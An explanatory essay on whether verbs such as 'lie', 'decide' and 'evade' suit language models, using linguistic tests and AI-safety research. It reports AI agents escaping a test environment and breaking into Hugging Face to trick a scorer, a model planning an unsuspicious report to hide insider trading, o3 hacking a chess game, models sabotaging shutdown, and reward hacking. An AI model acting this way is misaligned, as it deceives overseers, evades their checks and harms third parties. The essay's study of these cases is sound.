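# Do verbs such as "lie", "decide" and "evade" mislead when applied to language models?

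## What is in dispute when someone says that a model lied, decided or evaded?

English speakers now describe language models with verbs they mostly use for people. A user complains that a model lied about having tested some code, a researcher writes that a model decided to download a software library, and a journalist writes that a model evaded a check on its behaviour. Critics object that such sentences credit software with intentions it does not have. Defenders reply either that the verbs do not imply such intentions or that models do have them in the sense that matters. The practice they dispute is usually called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Such an attribution can be correct, as when someone says that a dog feels pain.

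### How language models and AI agents work

A language model is a program, trained on text, that produces new text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the words "The capital of France is", the program computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets a high one. The software then picks a piece, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

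The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well in a large collection of books, articles and web pages. They then train it on examples of the kind of answer they want. They also have it produce answers or actions, score the results, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring output becomes more frequent. The score, called the reward, may come from human raters or, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report on this kind of training, from something as simple as a win in a game. Sometimes the program gets a high score by a method the developers never intended, which engineers call reward hacking. If nobody notices, further training can make that method more common.

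This account is a mechanistic description, which covers only parts, inputs and computations, not aims or beliefs. A description of a human brain by its cells and chemistry would not mention aims either, so some critics are too quick to conclude that a mechanistic description makes a verb like "lie" unnecessary.

A chatbot's text goes to a person, who reads it and may reply. An AI agent is a language model that engineers have connected to tools, so that its output has effects. When the model produces a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can run for hundreds of steps without anyone reading the text. Many models also produce intermediate text, usually called "chain of thought", before they give an answer or issue a command. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini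 (2026) explains it as a kind of "thinking aloud", a phrase that is open to the same dispute.

The most recent dispute over wording concerned AI agents. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 that went on to take part in the attack. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, a week after the attack had peaked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", while METR and Redwood concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the test's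 automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

Both of those explanations describe behaviour over many steps. Other uses of the verbs describe a single piece of generated text, and a writer can easily slip from one use to the other. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) for the UK AI Security Institute, reviews an experiment that involves both. The experimenters told a model to manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure with a message about the company's poor results, and gave it an insider tip. When the model later had to report to its manager, its chain of thought sometimes included the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information", followed by a plan for a reply that would not raise suspicion. Someone who sees only the reply can compare it with the facts, but someone with the whole record can also ask whether the tip, the trade, the intermediate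 text and the reply form a coherent sequence, and can rerun the experiment to test whether the reply would have been different had the trade been legal.

Words for aims are also easier to justify when they describe a long run than when they describe a single false sentence, because a long run has later behaviour to predict. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, argues that a goal inferred from the first half of a run makes the second half far easier to forecast. This is an example of the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims.

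### What a sentence entails and what hearers infer from it

One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is. "Anna bought a red bicycle" entails "Anna bought a bicycle", so anyone who says the first and adds "but she didn't buy a bicycle" contradicts themselves.

An implicature is something that a hearer normally infers but that the speaker can take back. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Everyone understands that she is not going, yet she could add "but I'll look in after nine" without contradicting herself. An older edition of the encyclopedia gives the example "Some athletes smoke". Hearers conclude that not all athletes do, but the speaker can take that back too by adding "in fact, they all do".

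Much of the dispute over "lied" is about which of these relations connects the verb with an intention. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) treat the relation as entailment. They say that "told" and "lied", when used of a system, "entail communicative ability and intent". If they are right, "the model lied" is false of any model that lacks intent, and adding a disclaimer cannot make it true.

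*Trilemma* describes AI agents as "deceiving" one another but adds that it makes no claim about the mental states the word would denote in a human. This disclaimer is in effect an attempt to cancel an implicature. It works only if "deceive" suggests intent without including it in its meaning; if intent is part of the meaning, the disclaimer contradicts the description. Giving "deceive" a specialised sense, as computing did with "memory", would also avoid the contradiction, but researchers who rely on such a sense still have to state the conditions for using it.

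### Four ways in which a verb can mislead

The simplest objection to "the model lied" is that the sentence is false. Testing this objection requires knowing what the verb "lie" entails in English and whether anything in the model or its behaviour meets that condition. Surveys of what readers believe about AI do not help, because the sentence can be false even if nobody draws a harmful conclusion from it.

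A true sentence can also leave readers with a false belief. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". Few people would call it false, since clocks and road signs "say" things too. But Freire, Nahon and colleagues worry that "say" can encourage readers to take its grammatical subject for an intentional speaker. They suggest that the grammar may strengthen anthropomorphism without being a proper cause of it. Testing whether the wording has this effect requires experiments in which comparable groups of readers see the same content in different words and then answer questions about the system.

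Such experiments depend on which wordings researchers count as human-like. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gives a language model instructions for finding anthropomorphic phrases in short texts. Under these instructions, a phrase doesn't count just because the AI is its grammatical subject. "The AI thinks" counts, and so does "AI creates content", because it is taken to present the system as independently performing a meaningful action. The second example is debatable. Hardly anybody finds a human quality in "the printer makes copies", and a study that groups "creates" with "thinks" could attribute an effect to both when only one of them produces it.

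The dispute is also about responsibility, which a writer can shift without saying anything false about the software. Bender and Inie object to sentences that put the automated system "in the driver's seat", because these obscure what the people who build and use it have done. The columnist Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, applies the point to the Hugging Face incident. She argues that words such as "conspiring" and "rogue" make it easy to forget that OpenAI failed to use proper safeguards and, by its own admission, had seen warning signs months earlier. People also wrote the test's scoring rules, and a sentence that describes only what "the agents" did leaves those people out. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the rules with two co-authors. According to Financiarul, they found that an agent that could not solve a problem received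 the same failing mark whether it acknowledged the failure or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes of what happened.

A sentence can leave someone out without clearing them of blame. "The dog bit the postman" does nothing to reduce the owner's liability, and most readers know it. Asking readers whom they hold responsible would test whether "the agents broke in" makes them blame OpenAI less. Who set up the test is a separate question, to be checked in the documents. Bender and Inie also apply their criticism very broadly. Their examples of the driver's-seat problem include "AI systems need more and more power every year", but people can also say that a steelworks needs power without forgetting that it has owners.

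Finally, researchers can mislead themselves by mistaking their own label for a finding. Bender and Inie quote a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott recommended using a name like "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

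Summerfield and colleagues describe a modern case in which researchers reported how often models hacked the game when playing chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues think the claim of hacking is warranted for o3. But the researchers also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, reasoning that an agent that does something unexpected on purpose may be trying to confuse its opponent. Under this definition, a blunder can count as a trick, because the researchers assumed intention without first looking for evidence of it in the model.

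Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to sort claims by the evidence they need:

- A behavioural claim is that a model produces a certain kind of output at a certain rate in a stated setting. Counting is enough.
- A functional claim is that the output has some effect, for instance that it misleads the people who read it. This normally requires tests with people.
- A causal claim is that a particular training signal, prompt or internal mechanism brings the output about. It takes interventions, in which researchers change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes, and it takes tests of rival explanations.

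Gupta and colleagues observe that readers often take a term like "deception" as a causal claim when the experiment supports only a behavioural one. They cite work in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction in the prompt to allow shutdown. The researchers who reported this framed it as self-preservation. Other researchers later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The sabotage occurred on either account, but the term "self-preservation" had prematurely implied a cause.

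Gupta and colleagues want each study to define the words, not abolish them. Their example of deception is the production of false statements that increase reward while the model has access to the correct information. Summerfield and colleagues criticise unwarranted mentalistic language at length, but they still write that AI agents "may autonomously decide to download a relevant software library". The word "decide" does little harm there, because their point is that the agent took the step without an instruction, and that holds under almost any reading of the word.

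### Intention and consciousness

To intend something is, roughly, to have an aim that guides what one does. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as pain or the look of a colour. People can attribute either one without the other. They say that a newborn baby feels pain but plans nothing, and that a company intends to open a factory, although nobody supposes that the company feels anything. Freire and colleagues report that psychologists who study how people attribute minds draw a similar distinction between agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (feeling, pleasure, hunger). Attributing agency to a system does not automatically imply that it has experiences.

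In arguments about AI the distinction often gets lost. Olson objects to accounts in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they "wanted" to find an answer key. Her answer is that AI systems have no emotional register, consist of computer code and are not sentient. That refutes the accounts only if wanting requires feeling, and she gives no argument that it does. Her own column begins with agents that "deceived their human overseers", so she evidently accepts some verbs of this family for things she takes to feel nothing. (She does count herself among the people who should watch their language more closely.)

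A claim about intention needs its own test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes that a system has agency if an objective that belongs to the system itself drives its behaviour. This definition requires causal evidence that the objective organises what the system does, but not human-like consciousness or a theory of free will. It is hard to show that an objective belongs to the system. Training and the prompt together determine a model's response, apart from the randomness in picking each piece of text, and an objective that people supplied through either one can fully explain deceptive output. The researchers know of no experiment that rules this explanation out. Summerfield and colleagues make a related comparison to an actor, whose character may betray his friends on stage without revealing anything about the actor's own wishes. Someone can therefore reject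 "the model wanted to win" because the aim came from the prompt, without holding any opinion on whether machines feel.

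## Do action verbs require a subject that intends something?

The subject of an action verb in English can be a person, a tool or a natural force, as in "Anna opened the door", "The key opened the door" and "The wind opened the door". Anna probably meant to open the door, but a key and the wind can't intend anything. The verb is the same in all three sentences, so "open" does not entail that its subject intends to open something.

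Linguists usually call a subject that acts on purpose an "agent". That term can be confusing when the subject is an AI agent, so "intending subject" is safer. An effector is anything that brings something about, on purpose or not, such as a person, a key or the wind.

### What linguists have meant by "agent"

Cruse (1973), in *Some thoughts on agentivity*, started from a disagreement among his colleagues. Lyons had treated the subject of "see" as agentive, Fillmore had put it in another category, and Gruber had classed "see" as a non-agentive verb. Cruse argued that the one word covered four features, which *Agentivity Decomposition*, an online formalisation of his paper, lists with examples:

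- An act of will, as in "John deliberately drifted downstream".
- Force that comes from position, motion or energy, as in "The bullet smashed the collar-bone".
- Starting something by a command, as in "The warder marched the prisoners".
- Use of one's own bodily energy, as in "John ran".

These four features can occur separately. John can drift on purpose while the current moves him, and the bullet has force without will. Cruse also tested whether a sentence implies that its subject "did something". Any one of the four features is enough to pass, so the bullet passes. The linguist Ježek repeats another of Cruse's examples, "What the wind did was to blow the tree down". Asking what a model did therefore doesn't commit anyone to a view about its intentions. Ježek counts software among the things that are neither animate nor intentional but operate independently once somebody has triggered them.

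In 1991 David Dowty gave up the search for a single definition. He instead listed properties that a verb can entail of its subject: taking part willingly, being sentient or perceiving something, causing a change in something else, moving relative to something else and, with some doubt, existing independently of the event. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, gives "assassinate" as a verb that entails all of them. "See" entails sentience but not will or causation. "Fear" entails sentience and "enter" entails movement, so the only listed property their subjects share is independent existence. In Dowty's theory, the participant with the most of these properties becomes the subject, whichever properties they are.

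Dowty held that only sentient things can have a will. If so, a verb that entails a will also entails sentience, and Olson's objection that AI systems are not sentient would count against "the model lied" after all. But Dowty meant something somewhat different by sentience than Olson did. Levin explains Dowty's sentience as something like having a notion of the other participant in the event, and Dowty thought that it came in degrees, with computers and intelligent animals as his examples. Anyone who uses this argument against "lied" therefore has to say which kind of sentience they mean.

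Dowty's list also helps assess a suggestion by Freire and colleagues that active verbs may seem to presuppose somebody who acts intentionally. The examples of the wind and the door show that this is wrong about what the verbs mean, but it has some support as an account of what readers expect. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), a psychological study, participants rated the subjects of transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects. But they were rating Dowty's properties, which include causing and moving, and a subject can score well on those without any will. The result therefore does not show that readers of "ChatGPT says" imagine a speaker with intentions.

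### Holisky's principle

If "open" and "kill" do not entail an intention, it needs explaining why people hear one in "Larry killed the deer". Dee Holisky gave an answer in 1987, in a study of Tsova-Tush, a language of the Caucasus. Her principle is that hearers may take a human effector to be acting on purpose unless something indicates otherwise. Robert Van Valin and David Wilkins built the principle into a general theory in 1996, in which "effector" is the basic role and "agent" is only one way of understanding it. Van Hooste (2018), in *Instruments and Related Concepts at the Syntax-Semantics Interface*, explains their theory with three sentences:

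- "Larry killed the deer." Hearers assume that he meant to.
- "Larry killed the deer accidentally." The adverb removes the assumption, and the sentence is not contradictory.
- "Larry killed the deer intentionally." The adverb confirms what hearers had assumed anyway.

Van Hooste (2014) writes in slides for a conference talk that most verbs do not specify whether the subject intends the action, and that "Agency is an implicature". When the subject is Larry, hearers infer that he meant to do it mostly because they know he is a person.

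Holisky's principle covers only humans. In Van Valin and Wilkins's theory, an inanimate effector cannot be an intending subject, which is why "The explosion intentionally killed the deer" sounds wrong. Even with human subjects, hearers evidently judge intention by what they think the subject is capable of. "The baby intentionally broke the window" is doubtful because people consider a baby too young to do that on purpose, whereas calling the window-breaker a looter makes intention likely.

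A language model is neither human nor plainly inert. Van Hooste points out that Van Valin and Wilkins's ranking of possible subjects has no place for AI, and he tries to fill the gap with tests on computer viruses, robots and the AI in video games. A simple tool can't use another tool, so "The knife cut the bread with the blade" is wrong. A storm can destroy a barn with its strong winds, but nobody can use a storm as a tool. A computer virus can be a tool or use one, since Mara can breach a firewall with a virus and the virus can breach it with junk files. Mara can also command the virus to attack a mainframe, while commanding a storm is odd outside mythology. Van Hooste concludes that such software is closer to people than to storms, and he calls it a "pseudo-agent".

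These tests are weak evidence of intention. They show that people can direct the software and that the software can use other things. The same is true of a crane in Van Hooste's own examples, where John can pick up a crate with it and it can destroy a house with a boulder. "Command" is also a poor choice of verb, because giving a computer a command has long been a technical expression.

Two of Van Hooste's examples concern intention. Talking about video games, Dutch speakers told him that the AI had done something on purpose and that it apparently had a plan. He finds both sentences acceptable, although he doubts that "The computer virus grudgingly disabled the firewall" is. But players may say such things without meaning them literally. Van Hooste's informants also accept "The knife cut the bread" in languages where it normally sounds wrong, if the knife is a character in something like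 a fairy tale.

Holisky's principle, as worded, gives a hearer no reason to infer an intention from "The model deleted the files". A hearer who does infer one has either extended the principle to things that produce fluent language or relied on context, such as a quoted chain of thought.

### How to test a verb, with "kill" and "murder"

Linguists test whether a verb's meaning includes intention by adding words that conflict with intention. "Larry killed the lumberjack accidentally" is coherent, but "Larry murdered the lumberjack accidentally" is a contradiction. "The explosion murdered the lumberjack" also fails. According to Van Hooste, very few English verbs include intention in their meaning, as "murder" does. Adding "deliberately" is a less informative test, because speakers can use it for emphasis even with a verb that already entails intention.

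A clause with "in order to" makes hearers look for an intention. "John rolled down the hill" could describe an accident, but not once the speaker adds "in order to get to the road before the bikers got there". A ball cannot roll down the hill "in order to bounce into the lake", because it can't intend anything. But the clause can add an intention that the verb lacks, as in "Jesus died to save us from our sins", an example Van Hooste takes from Van Valin and Wilkins. Dying is normally something that happens to people, so the intention comes from the added clause.

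Machines complicate this test. "The valve opens in order to release the pressure" is a good sentence, although nobody thinks the valve has plans. The valve's purpose comes from the engineer who built it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. So someone can accept "The model evaded the filter in order to finish the task" and still think the only aim involved is the one in the user's instructions.

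Speakers can also try to deny the intention in a second clause. This works in "Larry killed the lumberjack, but he didn't mean to" but not in "Larry murdered the lumberjack, but he didn't mean to hurt anyone." "Murder" entails an intention, but not necessarily an intention to kill. In English law, a person who kills while meaning only to cause serious injury has committed murder, so "he didn't mean to kill anyone" would not contradict the first clause.

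A natural guess is that "lie" resembles "murder", while "decide" and "evade" resemble "kill". Linguists have mostly used verbs of killing, breaking and moving for these tests, so readers should check the judgements below on these three verbs against their own English. The main examples have people as subjects because everyone agrees that people can intend things.

### "Lie"

- "Tom deliberately lied about his age." Acceptable, with emphasis.
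- "Tom lied about his age by accident." Contradictory.
- "Tom lied about his age in order to get the job." Acceptable.
- "Tom lied about his age, but he believed what he said." Contradictory.

The verb "lie" does require a subject that intends something. A person who lies must mean to say something they believe to be false, but they don't need a plan, since "Tom lied before he had time to think" makes sense. Philosophers disagree about whether the person must also intend to deceive somebody.

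People say "The meeting's at three. No, I lied, it's at four" when they have only made a mistake. This apparent counterexample looks like a joke at the speaker's own expense, because "lied" doesn't work this way in a report about somebody else. If a colleague said that Tom had lied about the meeting, Tom could fairly protest that he had just got the time wrong.

"The camera never lies" is harder to classify. People use it to mean that photographs show what was there, although taken literally it would be trivially true, because cameras make no statements. Saying that a camera lied means that its picture gave a false impression, and some dictionaries list this as a separate sense of the verb. One way to check for separate senses is to use the verb once with both subjects. "The witness and the camera both lied" sounds like a pun, which suggests that the verb does not mean quite the same thing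 for each. The other tests also suggest this, because "The camera lied in order to flatter her" works only as a joke, while "The camera lied, but nobody meant it to" is coherent.

A writer could say that a language model lied in the sense that a camera lies, meaning only that its text was false or misleading. "The model lied about running the tests, but nothing in it registered whether they had run" is consistent in this sense, though contradictory in the ordinary sense of "lie". A writer who uses the camera sense cannot then treat the word as an accusation, because it reports only that the text was false or misleading.

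Bender and Inie wrote that both "told" and "lied" entail intent, but these results support the claim only for "lied". "Tom told her the secret by accident" is coherent, and a fuel gauge can tell a driver that the tank is empty. "Deceive" also seems looser than "lie", since a mirage can deceive travellers. If so, the disclaimer that *Trilemma* attaches to "deceiving" is at least not a contradiction.

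### "Decide"

Much depends on what follows "decide". With "to" and another verb, the tests come out like this:

- "Mary deliberately decided to leave." Odd.
- "Mary accidentally decided to leave." Odd.
- "Mary decided to leave in order to catch the last train." Acceptable, though the purpose is most naturally that of the leaving.
- "Mary decided to leave, but she never at any point intended to." Contradictory.

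Both adverbs sound odd because Mary forms an intention in deciding to leave, and she does not usually carry out an earlier intention to decide that way. The adverbs therefore don't show whether "decide" requires an intention, but trying to cancel the intention does. "Mary decided to leave but never intended to" is contradictory, because anyone who decides to leave thereby intends to leave, at least until they change their mind. In this construction, "decide" entails an intention rather than merely suggesting one.

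"Decide that" entails that the subject reached a judgement, which is a mental matter, but not that the subject had an aim. For example, "Mary decided that the bridge was unsafe, but she didn't intend to do anything about it" is consistent.

When the object is a contest or an outcome, the verb entails neither an aim nor a judgement:

- "The defender deliberately decided the match with an own goal." Acceptable, and scandalous.
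- "The defender decided the match by accident, with an own goal." Acceptable.
- "The defender decided the match in order to win a bet." Acceptable.
- "The defender decided the match, but he didn't mean to." Acceptable.

"The last goal decided the match" is literal, since "decide" here just means "settle", and "The judges and the weather decided the race" does not sound like a pun. Adding "deliberately" or "in order to" to the first sentence produces nonsense because a goal can't intend anything.

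In its ordinary sense, "The model decided to download a library" entails that the model had an aim. Summerfield and colleagues' sentence about AI agents that decide to download software has the same form. But "The model's output decided which file the program opened" is true as long as the output settled which file the program opened. Sentences such as "The program decides whether to retry" fall in between. Programmers use them without thinking of intentions, which raises the question of how a verb comes to be used this way.

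### "Evade"

- "The fugitive deliberately evaded the police." Acceptable.
- "The walker evaded the search party by accident, because he took a wrong turning." Acceptable, though "missed" would be more natural.
- "The fugitive evaded the police in order to see his daughter." Acceptable.
- "The walker evaded the search party, but he had no idea that anyone was looking for him." Acceptable.

With a human subject, "evade" strongly suggests a purpose, as expected from Holisky's principle, but the speaker can take the suggestion back. With some objects, this is harder to do. "She evaded tax by accident" sounds wrong to anyone who knows that tax lawyers reserve "evasion" for deliberate wrongdoing and call lawful arrangements "avoidance". "He evaded the question by accident" is also strange, perhaps because it is hard to dodge a question without noticing.

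"The asteroid evaded detection until June" is a literal example of evading without intention. Astronomers search for asteroids, and "The asteroid and the spy plane both evaded the radar" is an ordinary sentence. A typing error can also evade three proofreaders. In each case, somebody or something was looking or checking and failed to catch what was there. The more familiar example, "Sleep evaded her", is poor evidence because it is not literal. Nobody could catch sleep, and "The burglar and sleep both evaded her that night" is a joke.

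"The model evaded the check, but it had no aim of doing so" is therefore consistent. A critic can still object that readers will infer an aim, but that objection is about implicature. "The model tried to evade the check" does attribute an aim, because nobody can try to do something without aiming to do it. Adding "tried to" thus makes the claim much stronger, even though it may look more cautious because it doesn't report success.

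### When speakers disagree

All this depends on how sentences sound, and they don't sound the same to everybody. Van Hooste accepts "The spear killed the man" but rejects "The knife killed the man", reasoning that a spear is designed specifically to kill and a knife has many uses. Plenty of English speakers might accept both. He also describes acceptability in this area as a matter of degree. He reports that the Japanese verbs for "kill" and "break" include intention in their meaning, so the results for English don't automatically apply to translations.

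Some of the disagreement, though, is about what the subject is capable of rather than what the words mean. In his slides Van Hooste puts a question mark against "The dog broke the window intentionally". A dog owner who finds the sentence normal agrees with him about what "intentionally" means but probably believes that dogs can intend things. Likewise, people may accept or reject "The model deliberately lied" because of what they believe about models. "Tom lied by accident" avoids this problem, so test sentences about people are better evidence of what the verb means.

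Whether a phrase sounds human-like is a separate question from whether its verb requires an intention. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, found that terms such as "learn", "achieve", "predict" and "can" typically correlate with people labelling descriptions of language models as anthropomorphic. But "can" entails no intention, since a medicine can cause drowsiness. The labellers may have reacted to the rest of the sentence or to the suggestion of an ability, and neither reaction settles what a verb entails.

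Speakers may disagree about whether a verb such as "cheat" requires intent, even when the subject is a person. Somebody who unknowingly breaks a rule of a board game might say "I accidentally cheated", and another player might answer that it wasn't cheating. A writer who uses such a verb therefore can't rely on readers to choose the weaker meaning, which doesn't require intent. "Accidentally" also needs care, because it can apply to only part of what happened. "I accidentally tried to open someone else's car" is normal English, but the speaker meant to open a car and was mistaken only about which one.

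The table shows the results of the two most informative tests for "lie", "decide", "evade" and five other verbs common in reports about AI. The fourth column gives a sentence whose subject intends nothing.

| Verb | Adding "by accident" | Cancelling the intention | Subject without intentions | Does the verb entail an intention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie | "Tom lied by accident." Contradictory | "Tom lied, but he believed what he said." Contradictory | "The camera never lies." Figurative or a separate sense | Yes |
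| decide to | "Tom decided to go by accident." Odd, but uninformative | "Tom decided to go, but never intended to." Contradictory | "The car decided to break down." Figurative | Yes, the one formed in deciding |
| decide (an outcome) | "Tom decided the match by accident." Acceptable | "Tom decided the match, but he didn't mean to." Acceptable | "The last goal decided the match." Literal | No |
| evade | "Tom evaded the search party by accident." Acceptable | "Tom evaded the search party, but he didn't know about it." Acceptable | "The asteroid evaded detection." Literal | Usually not, but yes for tax |
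| hide (something) | "Tom hid the keys by accident when he put down his coat." Acceptable | "Tom's coat hid the keys, but he didn't mean it to." Acceptable | "The cloud hid the moon." Literal | No |
| hide (oneself) | "Tom hid from the guards by accident." Contradictory | "Tom hid from the guards, but he didn't mean to avoid them." Contradictory | "The moon hid behind a cloud." Figurative | Yes |
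| refuse to | "Tom refused to help by accident." Contradictory | "Tom refused to help, but he didn't mean to." Contradictory | "The car refused to start." Figurative | Yes |
| cheat | "Tom cheated by accident." Speakers may differ | "Tom cheated, but he thought the move was legal." Speakers may differ | "Bad light cheated the team of a win." Figurative | Unclear, but it strongly suggests one |
| try to | "Tom tried to open the safe by accident." Contradictory, unless he had the wrong safe | "Tom tried to open the safe, but that wasn't his aim." Contradictory | "The engine tried to start." Figurative | Yes |
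| say | "Tom said her name by accident." Acceptable | "Tom said yes, but he didn't mean to." Acceptable | "The sign says 'Closed'." Literal | No |

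## How do verbs come to cover new kinds of thing?

English speakers say that both birds and aircraft fly, and mean it literally, but they don't say that submarines swim. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI, explains that "swim" means to move through water by moving parts of one's body, while "fly" has no such requirement. Submarines use propellers, so they don't swim.

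This rule does not exclude machines as such. Engineers who build robotic fish with flapping tails say that the robots swim, and nobody objects. The meaning of "fly" also changed little when people applied it to aircraft, because the verb already covered many things without wings. People said that arrows flew long before there were aeroplanes, and the King James Bible of 1611 has sparks that "fly upward".

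Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that the Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. This is correct, though the equivalence is rough. Russian has two verbs, *plyt'* for movement in one direction and *plavat'* for movement in no single direction, and speakers use both for fish, people, ships and logs, whether the thing propels itself or drifts. Russian sailors, however, often insist that a ship "goes". CLICS, a database that compares word meanings across languages, lists *plavat'* under both "sail" and "float", and has similar entries for Bulgarian, Czech, Lithuanian and Ancient Greek. In *Verbs of aquamotion*, Lander, Maisak and Rakhilina distinguish swimming, sailing, drifting and floating, and classify languages as rich, middle or poor in verbs for this kind of motion.

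So a Russian who applies *plavat'* to a submarine and an English speaker who denies that it swims don't disagree about the submarine, since both know it has a propeller. Two people who argue over whether a language model "decides" may also differ only in how they use the word, or they may disagree about the model.

### Is it only a question of usage?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. He proposed asking instead whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he expected computers to do fairly well at this in about fifty years. He also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

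The prediction does not distinguish between two changes that can happen separately. "Think" could take on a broader meaning, as "fly" already had. Or people could keep the old meaning and come to believe that machines do what a person does when thinking. Only in the second case would people have learned something about machines, or thought they had.

Turing already applied such verbs to machines. A machine could give itself away in the conversation by being too good at arithmetic, so he supposed that it would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the questioner. Other people have been slower to adopt this usage. Giancotti's *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking* describes a long online argument among programmers about whether anyone should use such words for language models. One of them wanted a new word, because "thinking" seemed to overstate what the models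 do and "selecting the next word based on a complex statistical model" seemed to understate it.

The best-known dismissal of Turing's question of whether machines can think is Edsger Dijkstra's. In his talk *The threats to computing science* (1984), he called it "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was explaining how early computing had lost sight of its own subject, and he blamed that question and John von Neumann's comparisons between computers and brains. But he also thought that words could mislead, and in the same talk he accused the computer industry of misleading the public, citing a company that advertised "Thought Processors". In another talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he complained that people plan for the future in "yesterday's vocabulary", whose words don't quite fit.

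In *Language and Nature* (1995) and *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese to asking whether aeroplanes fly or robots murder. He considered these matters of decision, not fact, because they only concern whether to extend an ordinary word. He remarked that English speakers say that chickens fly and long jumpers don't, though a champion jumper covers perhaps a tenth of a champion chicken's distance.

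If Chomsky is right, no experiment on a model can establish that "think" is the correct word for what it does, because English speakers have not settled what would count as thinking. Nobody could then call "the model thinks" true or false, though critics could still call it confusing or inconvenient. The dispute would have to be about the effects of talking one way or the other. Russell and Norvig took much the same view, writing that thinking machines had been a practical possibility for only about fifty years, too short a time for the word to settle.

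A decision about how to use a verb still leaves questions of fact open. English speakers settled what "swim" requires, but a zoologist who wants to know whether a newly found animal swims still has to watch it move. Chomsky's example of murder shows this better than his example of flying. "Murder" entails an intention, and a parliament could change that by passing a law that any killing by a robot is murder, but the law would not settle whether a particular robot had an intention. Likewise, choosing a verb cannot settle whether the model in the experiment with the insider tip would have written a different report to its manager if the trade had been legal.

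People sometimes apply a word to a new kind of thing because it has the property the word refers to. Russell and Norvig give the example of urea, which chemists knew from living bodies before Friedrich Wöhler made it in the laboratory. Chemists agreed that artificial urea was urea because it had the right physical properties. Artificial flowers, however, are not flowers, and an indistinguishable copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso, because that name depends on who painted it. Russell and Norvig conclude that whether behaviour or origin counts is a matter of convention, and that there is no convention yet for minds.

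They also point out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulation of addition is addition and a simulated chess game is a chess game. This suggests considering each verb separately. Some verbs require only the right result, so a program that produces the result does what the verb describes. Other verbs also require that the result come about in a certain way, so someone has to check how the program produced it.

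### General senses, specialised senses and metaphors

A verb that people apply to a new kind of thing can end up in one of three conditions. It may have a general sense, a single meaning that covers both the old and the new subjects. "Compute" is an example. In 1950 a computer could still be a person, and Turing wrote of the paper used by "a human computer". "The clerk and the laptop both computed the tax" is now an ordinary sentence, and "computed" means the same thing for both.

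The verb may instead acquire a specialised sense, a separate meaning with its own conditions of use. For example, a server crashes when it suddenly stops working, with no collision involved. Or the new use may remain a live metaphor, which speakers understand through the old meaning and would withdraw if someone took it literally, as with "The printer hates me."

Verbs can spread from things to people, as "want" did. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, traces its meaning from "lack" in the thirteenth century to "need" in the fifteenth and "desire" only in the eighteenth. In 1711 a writer in *The Spectator* could say that a whip "wanted a lash", meaning that it had none. We therefore can't tell from a verb's history which of its subjects it properly applies to.

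Giving one verb two subjects, as with the witness and the camera that both lied, helps to tell these conditions apart:

- "The suspect and the program both evaded detection."
- "The witness and the thermometer both lied."

When "evaded" is applied to a suspect and a program in the same sentence, hearers find one meaning that suits both, since something was looking for each and found neither. Security engineers have long used the verb this way for malware. Hearers can't find a shared meaning when "lied" is applied to a witness and a thermometer, because the witness said something she believed to be false and the thermometer merely gave a wrong reading. The sentence sounds like a joke, as does Dickens's description of a lady who went home "in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair".

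The test has limits, because a sentence can sound normal and still combine two meanings. In "The book weighs a kilo and contradicts itself", the paper weighs a kilo and the text contradicts itself. The test also can't distinguish a specialised sense from a metaphor, since "The lorry and the server both crashed" sounds like a pun too. Asking whether the verb really applies is more useful for that. The server really did crash, but the printer doesn't really hate anybody, and most people would say that the thermometer was wrong but didn't really lie.

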